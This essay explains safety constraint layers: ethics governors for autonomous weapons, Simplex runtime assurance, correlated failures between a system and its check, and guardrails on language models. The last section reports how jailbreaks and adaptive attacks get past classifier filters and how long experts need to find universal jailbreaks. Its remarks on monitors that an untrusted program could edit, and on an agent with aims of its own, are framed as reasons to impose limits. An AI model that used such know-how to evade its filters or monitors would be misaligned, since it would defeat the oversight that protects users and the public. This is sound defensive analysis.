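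That sounds callous, and whether it is depends on how they set the level. They don't just count deaths. Suppose that 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of being killed, so that 40 of them will probably die. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 deaths. Another leaves only 11, but does so by raising the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000. Simpson and Müller reject the policy with 11 deaths, because it puts some people in greater danger for the benefit of others. Robots would do the same if they kept one side's soldiers safe by endangering the other side's civilians. So if *r*₁ is a civilian's risk of unjust death from an all-human army, and *r*₂ is the risk from an army with robots, they require:

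*r*₂ < *r*₁

They also require *r*₂ to be as low as technology allows. This is stricter than asking whether robots would save lives overall, because the lives of soldiers who stay home don't count towards it.

Sparrow rejects this kind of comparison. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse it by pointing out that others kill three. We expect soldiers never to kill civilians deliberately or negligently, and Sparrow thinks we should not send a machine that we expect to fall short of this standard. He is also not persuaded if civilians say they would prefer the robots, because people who must choose between robots and heavily armed teenagers have not freely consented to either.

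The disagreement is about whether an error counts as negligence when people foresee it and have done their best to reduce it. Simpson and Müller seem right that it need not, since armies also know that some of their shells will land in the wrong place. But their test is harder to pass than it looks. First, it has to cover all the attacks robots would make, including those an army would never have risked its own soldiers on. If robots halved the civilian deaths per attack and commanders ordered three times as many attacks, civilian deaths would rise by half. Müller himself expects autonomous weapons to make war more likely in the short run. Second, someone has to measure *r*₂. Simpson and Müller observe that showing whether a malaria drug is acceptably safe takes figures from many patients, not one patient's hallucinations. A governor's first real trial would involve civilians who, unlike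 patients in a drug trial, had not volunteered.

A governor could make it easier to assign blame. Arkin's responsibility advisor records who accepted which rules, and Müller argues that a robot's digital records would make it easier to establish what happened than it usually is in war. But a record of who accepted the rules doesn't show that they could have foreseen the robot's mistake. For example, an operator who approved a rule about enemy convoys would have had no way to know that the software would mistake a line of school buses for a convoy.

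The political theorist Elke Schwarz worries that such arrangements make responsibility disappear while appearing to assign it. Her chapter in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis, 2025) criticises Arkin's proposal and several more recent defences of autonomous weapons. Some defenders treat responsibility as a burden that soldiers should be spared. Cappuccio and co-authors, for example, argue that armies ought to replace soldiers with machines because machines can't be traumatised by killing. Other defenders want to distribute responsibility among programmers, manufacturers, commanders and even the machine. Schwarz borrows the term "agency laundering" for using a technical system in a decision in a way that obscures who is morally responsible for it. She thinks responsibility is a relationship between people, who know that they can hurt each other and that others will judge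 them. A machine can't take part in that relationship, however carefully its makers specify its functions.

Schwarz also criticises the use of tolerance levels, arguing that such reasoning loses sight of the victims. This objection does not fit Simpson and Müller well, since their test is about the victims' risk. It is much more convincing against the argument from trauma, which treats the death of another person mainly as a problem for the killer. Her warning about spreading responsibility too thinly also has support from outside war. She describes a case in which one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed a pedestrian. The system's designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside crossings and had delayed its braking to make the ride more comfortable. The driver, whose job was to watch the road, faced criminal charges, but the company did not.

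### Objections to a governor that works perfectly

The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that killing in war is legitimate only if a person has made an informed and considered decision to do it, however well a machine performs. In his view, an officer can delegate that decision to another person, who can answer for it and whom the officer must then supervise, but nobody can delegate it to a machine, because a machine can't answer for anything. Asaro compares this to a trial, where the defendant has a right to have people consider whether the law fits the case. If software ever became better than soldiers at recognising civilians, he would have it advise the soldiers.

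Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that this gives up too much. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that any argument for a ban has to outweigh strong moral reasons for the technology. MacIntosh, another defender, rejects the view that a person should be able to reconsider up to the last moment, as an official can stay an execution with a phone call. He calls deploying such weapons "the perfection of the rule of law". He has a point, since a rule protects people poorly if soldiers forget it when they are angry or afraid. But the rule of law also needs someone to notice when a rule doesn't fit the case, and Asaro doubts that a machine could do that.

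Asaro's objection is to the controller, because a governor that can only stop attacks has no authority to kill. If an army fitted one to a remotely piloted drone, a person would still decide on each attack. This would satisfy Asaro's principle and still give some protection against an angry or careless pilot. The army would lose the speed of an autonomous weapon, and the drone would need a working radio link. These drawbacks would matter a great deal for a submarine, which has to avoid transmitting, and much less for a drone circling a village.

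In his 2016 article, Sparrow concedes more to Arkin than Asaro does. He accepts that robots could be reliable in some settings, and that his own argument about responsibility may assume more autonomy than many planned weapons will have. He still thinks using such robots would be wrong. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person, so that an attack expresses an attitude towards the enemy that he or she could recognise. If a robot chooses the target, nobody seems to have taken any attitude towards the person it kills.

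Sparrow acknowledges a problem with this argument. If the robot is only a tool, the relationship is between the victim and the officer who launched it. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away doesn't know who will die either, and most people don't think this alone makes cruise missiles wrong. So he appeals to convention instead. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on what a society believes. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots that are allowed to kill. He takes it to mean that most people think sending a robot to kill someone is treating that person like vermin, and he considers this enough to justify a ban.

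As Sparrow admits, an argument from convention is weaker than many critics would like. People may also dislike killer robots because they expect them to malfunction, in which case evidence of reliability could change their minds. But convention does matter in the laws of war, and a governor can't answer the objection by preventing more mistakes. Even if the robot correctly identifies an enemy soldier and kills them lawfully, Sparrow considers that way of dying degrading.

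### What a better layer could fix

A better layer could partly answer the objection about perception. If the governor had its own sensors, or intelligence from a source the controller didn't use, the same error would be less likely to affect both. Independent inspection would reduce the conflict of interest that worries Matthias, and good records would help establish who was at fault. All of these measures can fail, but people can improve them and test whether they work better.

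A soldier can refuse a lawful-looking order that the rules don't cover, but a constraint layer can't while it remains a fixed list of rules. No layer could make an autonomous weapon acceptable to Asaro or Sparrow. Anyone who agrees with them should reject the weapon however low its miss rate is, so the miss rate should matter only to people who disagree with them.

The objections that a better layer could overcome are also the most widely applicable. The hospital's dose check reads the same patient record as the dosing assistant, so a wrong weight in the record can mislead both. A company that sells a chatbot loses customers when its filter blocks harmless requests, so it has a reason to loosen the filter. Responsibility gaps appear wherever a system acts in ways its makers couldn't foresee, though they are easier to accept when the harm is financial. Matthias suggests insuring such machines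 and treating them as liable in civil law, much as the law already treats companies. He doesn't think this would work for crimes, where someone has to bear moral guilt.

Asaro's argument also applies to some non-lethal decisions. He would not let a machine replace a judge, because people whose rights are at stake are entitled to have another person consider their case. His argument is much weaker against a drug pump, because patients mostly want the right dose. Sparrow's argument about respect depends on the special meaning of killing an enemy, so it hardly applies to the pump.

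## When do engineers accept an untrusted component behind a trusted check?

Engineers accept an untrusted component behind a check if they can verify the check and the system can still return to a safe state after the check intervenes. Aircraft, reactors and medical devices have relied on such arrangements for decades. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

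In the Simplex architecture, an unverified, high-performance controller runs the system most of the time. A monitor hands control to a simpler, verified controller when the system gets too close to danger. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was originally meant to let engineers try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and upgrade them while they were running. Engineers now use it to contain controllers that learn from data, although they have to design a new switching rule for each use.

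Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the idea with a sorting program. Suppose a fast program is too complicated to verify, but engineers have verified a slow one. The fast program works on the list through a verified routine that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. The system then checks the order in one pass. If the order is wrong, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and would be even if a person took its place.

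Most commands to a machine are harder to check than a sorted list. A monitor usually can't determine whether a particular rudder movement on an aircraft is correct. Sha proposes judging the state that a command would lead to. If the simple controller could still recover from that state, the command goes through, even if a better one was available. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight-control software was new and complex, so the aircraft also has a secondary controller based on the Boeing 747's, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the older design can handle.

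### Leaving enough room to recover

Aerospace engineers call the general approach runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates its central difficulty with a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't yet broken a safety rule, because it hasn't hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time. A monitor that acts only after a rule is broken will always act too late.

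Let *A* be the set of allowed states, in which the system is breaking no safety rule at that moment. The safe set, *S*, is a part of *A* that the system never has to leave, provided that the fallback takes over in time. If the state *x* is in *S* at time *t*₀, the fallback can keep it in *S* at every later time. For the car, the monitor has to brake while this is still true:

*d* > *v*² / (2*a*) + *vt*

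Here *d* is the distance to the wall, *v* is the speed, *a* is how hard the car can brake, and *t* is the time the monitor takes to react. At 100 miles per hour, with good brakes on a dry road (8 metres per second squared) and a reaction time of a tenth of a second, the car needs about 130 metres to stop. On ice, where it might brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs about a kilometre. A monitor designed for a dry road would therefore brake far too late on ice, even if its software had no bugs. Hobbs and colleagues make the general point that the guarantee is void if the real system differs significantly from the model.

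Four conditions have to hold for a layer like this to work:

- Engineers can define the safe states. For the car, this takes a short formula.
- The monitor can trust its sensors. In 2008, an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because software handled false spikes in its sensor data badly.
- There is enough time to detect the danger, switch and recover.
- The fallback works from every state in which the monitor might switch to it.

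Sha adds that faults in the untrusted component must not be able to corrupt the check or the fallback. If a program can edit its own monitor, the monitor can't be relied on to constrain it.

The fallback doesn't have to do the main controller's job. A delivery robot's fallback can be to stop. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this arrangement as separating capability from authority, meaning that a learned controller can propose any action but controls the machine only while the monitor permits it.

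If the conditions hold, engineers can retrain or replace the base system without repeating the whole safety argument. This is attractive for AI systems because their developers release new versions faster than anyone could certify them. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), which covers language-model planners as well as learned controllers, warns that a widely used way of certifying such checks violates the conditions that make this possible. Hobbs and colleagues also caution that runtime assurance should increase confidence in a system, not replace all confidence in its main controller.

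### Rescued pilots and learned controllers

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over the Arizona desert passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. A runtime assurance system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

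In the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, the untrusted component is the pilot. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory also says that flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98% of these. Both organisations have an interest in the system's success, and a count of rescues doesn't show how often it failed to act. But the rescues are real, and the task suits a constraint layer unusually well because the terrain is mapped and doesn't move, the recovery manoeuvre is simple, and a pilot almost never has a good reason to fly into the ground.

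A newer filter for the F-16 changes the pilot's commands gradually instead of switching controllers. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that in flights in September 2024, the filter passed all 14 test points, including some where pilots deliberately tried to break the limits. Even if these had been random trials, 14 successes couldn't have ruled out a failure rate of nearly 20% with 95% confidence, so the case for the filter depends mostly on the mathematics behind it.

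*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) tested Simplex on a robot controller trained by trial and error. Simplex kept the robot within 0.9 metres of its path, as planned. On one path it never had to intervene, and the robot averaged 0.543 metres per second, almost as fast as without Simplex. On a square path it did intervene, and the robot stayed on the safe controller for long periods because the design required 12.45 seconds between switches. A larger safe set would have left the learned controller in charge for longer.

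A common drawback of a Simplex layer is that the monitor has to intervene early and often when engineers can prove that the fallback works in only a small set of states. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) try to reduce this problem by recalculating the safe set as conditions change and choosing among several verified fallbacks. In tests, their architecture kept a robot safe when they injected faults, and it kept a controller that had learned by imitation within safe limits.

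### Why multiplying the failure rates is misleading

Many checks come without a proof that they work in every case. Their makers have a miss rate from testing, and it is tempting to multiply it by the base system's failure rate. Suppose that 1 in 100 of a dosing assistant's orders is dangerous and that the check misses 1 dangerous order in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the share of orders that are dangerous and get through is:

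0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose that 5% of the dangerous orders are due to a wrong weight in the patient's record, which misleads the check as well, so it misses all of these orders. For the other 95%, it still misses 1 in 1,000. The result is:

0.01 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00051, or about 1 in 2,000.

The system is about 50 times more dangerous than the first calculation suggested. A better check would hardly help, because even if it missed only 1 in 10,000 of the other dangerous orders, the total would still be about 1 in 2,000. Weighing patients again would help much more.

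The general form of this calculation comes from research on redundant software. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, considered programs that different people write separately from the same specification. Let *θ*(*x*) be the proportion of such programs that fail on an input *x*. If two programs are chosen at random, the probability that both fail on that input is *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this becomes:

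P(both fail) = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which is very unlikely for a real task. So even if the programmers never communicate, their programs will tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which an average program fails on 58 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on about one input in 30,000, but in the example they do so on 37 in 10,000.

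A constraint layer isn't a second copy of the base system, so it may find different cases difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs that people develop by different methods. If *a*(*x*) is the probability that the base system fails in case *x*, and *b*(*x*) is the probability that the check would miss the failure, then:

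P(both fail) = average of *a* × average of *b* + covariance of *a* and *b*

The covariance is positive if the assistant and the check tend to fail in the same cases. Suppose that 1 patient in 2,000 has a wrong weight on record, that this always leads to a dangerous order, and that the check always misses it. The check's average miss rate over all patients is then 0.0015, which looks almost as good as 0.001. The product of the averages is 0.000015, but the covariance is about 0.000495, or 97% of the total risk. Testing the assistant and the check separately would not reveal the covariance.

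The covariance could also be negative if the check were especially good at the cases that confuse the base system, and the two together would then be safer than independence implies. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming this for a real system, but engineers can at least try to make the two parts differ. *GURU* (2026) cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main common-cause concern with digital controls is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that shared faults are common in learned components too, and recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. By the same reasoning, a guard model trained on much the same text as the model it guards will probably fail on some of the same cases.

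### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known evidence that separate programs fail together comes from Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for part of a missile-defence system. Each student wrote a program that used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared their outputs with those of an extensively tested "gold" program.

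Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and the worst was right 99.03% of the time. If they had failed independently at these rates, more than one would have failed in about 126 cases. That happened in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, and the threshold for rejecting independence at the 99% level was 2.33.

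The students made some of the same mistakes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. About half of the faults affected at least two programs. Programs from the two universities shared failures, and even the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as other students.

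The experiment used only one small problem, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to others. Supporters of redundant software criticised the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds that some of these critics had misdescribed it. Redundancy can still improve reliability. Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three programs deciding by majority vote were on average about 10 times more reliable than single programs. But the groups would have been more than 600 times more reliable if the programs had failed independently, and some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

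Testing cannot show that the most critical systems are reliable enough. Commercial aviation requires that a catastrophic failure happen less than about once in a billion flight hours (about 114,000 years). In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at such low rates.

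### Why a simple check is worth more

Engineers can multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent, but only if the check is very simple. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) developed this method in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* from a problem at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it was free of faults, so it was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The second is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

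Call the complex part A and the simple part B. Let *p*A be the probability that A fails in a random case. Let *p*B be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one case in which it would fail. For the system to fail, A has to fail and B has to be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails every time A does. Then:

P(system fails) ≤ *p*A × *p*B

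The multiplication is valid because B's imperfection doesn't vary from case to case. If A fails, the case was probably a difficult one, so any ordinary second system would be more likely to fail too. But the difficulty of a case doesn't affect whether B's design contains a fault.

In practice, *p*B is a judgement based on proofs, inspection and testing, and something that affects both parts could still undermine it. For example, the engineers might have misunderstood what the whole system needs to do. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term, *C*, for the probability of a common cause. With plausible and fairly cautious values, the result is:

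*C* + *p*A × *p*B = 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002, or 2 in 100,000.

Half of this risk comes from *C*. If engineers improved both parts until *p*A and *p*B were 1 in 10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000. British guidance for civil nuclear plants recommends that assessors never claim a probability below 1 in 100,000 for common-cause faults.

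This approach works well for a table of maximum doses, because a pharmacist can check every entry and a programmer can prove that the comparison works. But if a classifier's makers know that it misses 1 harmful request in 1,000, they know it is imperfect, so *p*B is 1 and the bound is no better than the base system's own failure rate. The worst-case assumption about B is very pessimistic, so the classifier may still prevent a great deal of harm, but its makers have to measure how much on the cases where the base system actually fails. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, later extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" part, which may have faults but almost never fails. A classifier that misses 1 harmful request in 1,000 fails far too often to qualify.

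Even a flawless table would let through dangerous orders caused by wrong weights, unless the check got the weight from another source, such as a scale built into the bed.

### Monitoring the wrong thing

According to Littlewood and Rushby, aviation guidelines already suggest that a simple monitor built to Level A, the strictest standard of software assurance, can make up for a main system built only to Level C. But even a perfect monitor can't ensure safety if it checks an inadequate property, as two Airbus incidents illustrate.

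In February 2005, an A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks that fed them had run dry. Other tanks held plenty of fuel, but the computer that moved it couldn't get its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored for low fuel, but the aircraft's warning system discarded its signal unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have given a much earlier warning and probably few false alarms.

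In May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an A300, went into a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' main instruments went blank while they were trying to regain control. The monitor worked as intended, but its designers had chosen a poor sign of faulty data and a dangerous fallback.

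Littlewood and Rushby include such cases by counting both missed dangers and false alarms. Roughly, the risk is the rate of each failure multiplied by the harm it does, summed over the two. Engineers can tolerate quite a few false alarms that only send the crew to a checklist, but almost none that blank the instruments, and in that case it may be better not to have the monitor at all.

### Payments, doses and free text

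An AI agent that pays a company's invoices can satisfy most of the conditions for a trusted check. Suppose it may pay only approved suppliers and no more than £10,000 a day in total. If *s* is what it has already paid today and *q* is the payment it proposes, the check allows the payment only if:

*s* + *q* ≤ 10,000

This follows Sha's principle of judging the resulting state. A limit of £1,000 per payment would be much weaker, because the agent could still make 500 payments. The bank's own ledger can supply *s*, so the check doesn't have to rely on the agent's records. A payment can wait, so the fallback is to leave the invoice for a person. The agent can still pay the wrong supplier, but it can't lose more than £10,000 a day, whether it makes a mistake, falls for a forged invoice or has aims of its own.

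Drug dosing satisfies the conditions less completely. Sha's example is a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient, but the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button. It can do this by limiting the total dose over each period. The safe set is less certain than for a bank account, because the same dose can affect two patients very differently. Whether the fallback is safe also depends on the drug. Withholding morphine causes pain but is rarely dangerous, whereas suddenly stopping a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure can be fatal.

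Free text has some advantages over an aircraft. An answer has no momentum, so a developer can hold it until a filter has finished, although many chatbots give this up by displaying words as the model produces them. A refusal is also an easy fallback and usually a safe one. (Handing the request to a weaker model is more useful, but that model is another language model that nobody has verified.)

Nobody can define the set of safe answers. The same explanation of how a lock works can help a locksmith or a burglar. Several harmless answers may also add up to a harmful one, and no equation predicts what a reader will do with them. Without a definition, engineers can't prove the filter correct, so they have to rely on a measured miss rate.

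Open-ended actions on a computer can be harder still, because the fallback may fail too. Stopping an agent halfway through converting a database may do more harm than letting it finish. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* compares its proposal for supervising such agents with Simplex and acknowledges a difference. The proposal's gate can block any change that hasn't been approved, but the judgement that a change is harmless remains probabilistic.

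Developers can still put a verifiable check on some narrow actions within an open-ended job. An agent that has no permission to delete backups can't delete them, even if it mistakenly tries to. *GURU* does something similar for engineering and operations work. Its AI agents make proposals, and a rules engine decides whether to accept them. The trusted tier is conventional software that engineers have validated, such as a collision-avoidance algorithm. This works best where conventional software can already do a safe version of the task.

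Verified limits also have a big advantage over measured miss rates when someone is trying to cause harm. Littlewood and Rushby accept a measured failure rate only if the test cases occur with the same probabilities as in real use. An attacker breaks that condition by picking requests because they get through, but the daily limit on payments still applies.

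## How well do guardrails on language models hold under attack?

Good guardrails stop almost all ready-made attacks and can increase the time an expert needs to break them from ten minutes to several hours, but they have not kept determined experts out. A jailbreak is an input that makes a guarded model give what its safeguards should withhold. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a class of requests, such as questions about chemical weapons. Someone with no scientific training would need help with many steps in a row to make such a weapon, and a universal jailbreak would make the guarded model about as helpful as an unguarded one.

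The case for a guardrail rests on tests, and the results depend heavily on who attacks and how long they keep at it.

### How developers train and place the filters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail the guardrail that the AI company Anthropic developed for its Claude models. The guardrail consists of two classifiers, both language models trained for this one job. The input classifier checks a request before Claude answers it, and the output classifier checks the answer as Claude writes it.

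Training starts from a "constitution", which is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account for the public, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The researchers then turn the list into training data:

1. A model with no training in refusing requests writes thousands of examples for the categories on the list, both harmful and harmless, with answers.
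2. Software varies the examples by translating them, rewording them and imitating the style of known jailbreaks.
3. Another model invents new attacks, which the researchers add to the examples.
4. The researchers train the classifiers on all of this, together with harmless requests that contractors have written.

If a new danger appears, the developers can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the base model. The list needs permitted categories as well as forbidden ones, because otherwise the classifiers block too many harmless requests. A chemist can check the list by reading it, but can't check the trained classifiers that way.

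The output classifier has to work before it has seen the whole answer, because chatbots display words as they produce them. After each token (a word or part of one), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If *p*ₜ is the estimate after *t* tokens and *c* is the threshold, the answer stops at the first *t* for which:

*p*ₜ > *c*

A lower threshold stops harmful answers sooner but also cuts off more harmless ones. Text already on the screen stays there, so a late stop reveals part of the answer. In the first large test, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak as a result. Sharma and colleagues did not count it because the classifier had flagged the answers. That is a reasonable way to score a classifier, but a real attacker would still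 have received the answers.

### The tests of 2025

For that first test, Anthropic added a prototype guardrail to Claude 3.5 Sonnet to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack the system, and 183 of them actively took part. The participants knew how the system worked. Each had to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, for a reward of up to $15,000. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

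Over two months the participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, by a cautious estimate, and sent in 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions. When the researchers counted only answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, the most successful participant had answers to six questions and needed several jailbreaks to get them.

But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. No company could sell a chatbot that refused so often, so the test mainly showed what a filter can do when the refusal rate doesn't matter.

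Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers, new thresholds and a longer list of permitted content. In a test on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which was not statistically significant. Running the system took 23.7% more computation. The researchers designed some of the synthetic prompts to get past classifiers, but all the prompts were set before the test, so the 4.4% applies only to attackers who don't adapt after a refusal.

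In February 2025, Anthropic tested a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet against attackers who could react to its defenses. For a week, members of the public could try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least the first question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days. By the end of the seventh day four people had, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with something close to one.

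Anthropic points out that two things made its demonstration easier to beat than a real deployment. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of fixing weaknesses as participants found them. Both points are fair, but a real attacker can take longer than a week.

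The researchers also measured how much each part contributed, using a sample of prompts from the first test. A Claude model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and safety training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier lowered it to 0.5%. Nearly all of the protection in this sample therefore came from the added classifiers, though the comparison probably understates the effect of safety training, because people had written these prompts to get past a model that already had it.

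### A cheaper filter that reads the model's internals

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the 2025 design that takes far less computation to run. The 2025 output classifier evaluated each answer without the request that prompted it. An answer can look harmless unless it is read alongside the request, so the new classifier evaluates the two together. This change alone worked better but increased computation by 50%.

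A two-stage design reduces the computation needed. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the base model already computes internally as it produces each word, so it adds almost no computation. If the probe's score is high, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether it is blocked. About 5.5% of traffic went to the second stage. That many false alarms are tolerable because the probe alone can't block an exchange.

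This arrangement also reduces the problem of shared failures. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe and the classifier could therefore each catch some attacks the other missed, even though they had learned from the same kind of data. However, a probe works only with the model it reads, so a new base model needs a new probe.

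The researchers paid people to attack each version. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| Version | Computation (earlier design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Request and answer judged together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
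| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The 0.05% figure comes from a month when the final version scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours trying to break that version. They found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find, and no jailbreak got answers to all eight questions.

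The newer design certainly costs less, but its gain in robustness is less certain because it depends on a single high-risk jailbreak found in 198,000 attempts. At the earlier design's rate, that many attempts would have produced about 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance alone.

Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two jailbreaks that had worked against the earlier design. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. With either jailbreak, an attacker who can't tell right answers from wrong ones would risk relying on wrong ones. But the gap between the two scores suggests that a better jailbreak might reduce accuracy less.

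### When attackers adapt to the defence

Defences often look strong because researchers test them on old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence. The reported success rates for attackers had been near zero for most of the 12, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence let through 2% of the attacks on a standard list and 96% of the adaptive ones.

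Four of the 12 defences were filters separate from the model. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of these and 71% of the time against the fourth. Combining several filters did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 people. On a selected set of tasks, the contestants together beat every defence, while an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time.

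These rates don't carry over directly to a guardrail like Anthropic's. At least three of the four filters were small classifiers, and the filter tests used instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as an email, rather than questions about weapons. The automated attack could also see how confident the filter was, which a company would not normally reveal. But the results show that a low miss rate on a fixed list of attacks, including the 4.4%, is almost no guide to the miss rate against someone who studies the defence.

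Tests of newer models have found a similar gap. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (Franco, 2026) ran automated attacks on both models with 7,826 harmful requests. (Fable 5 is the model whose public release depended on filters.) Fixed attacks that disguised the request failed almost every time, and adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successes. The strongest attack succeeded on roughly 11% of requests to Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that even the best models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". "Reliably" is accurate for an attacker who will accept any harmful answer, but too strong for one who needs a particular answer, because most requests still failed.

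### How long experts need

The UK's AI Security Institute has probably attacked more deployed guardrails than any other outside body. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested, with answers almost as accurate as those of an unguarded model. The time this took changed, however. For one leading model, the experts needed only ten minutes to find and apply a jailbreak that was already public. For another, released six months later, they had to invent a new one, which took more than seven hours. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies guard against more heavily than almost any other kind. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team, gives times ranging from about 30 minutes to five hours for different companies' latest models.

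The institute found almost no correlation between a model's capability, as measured by a science test, and its resistance to attack. It attributes the differences in resistance to how much effort each company put into its defences. Openly released models did badly because anyone who downloads the model can switch the filters off.

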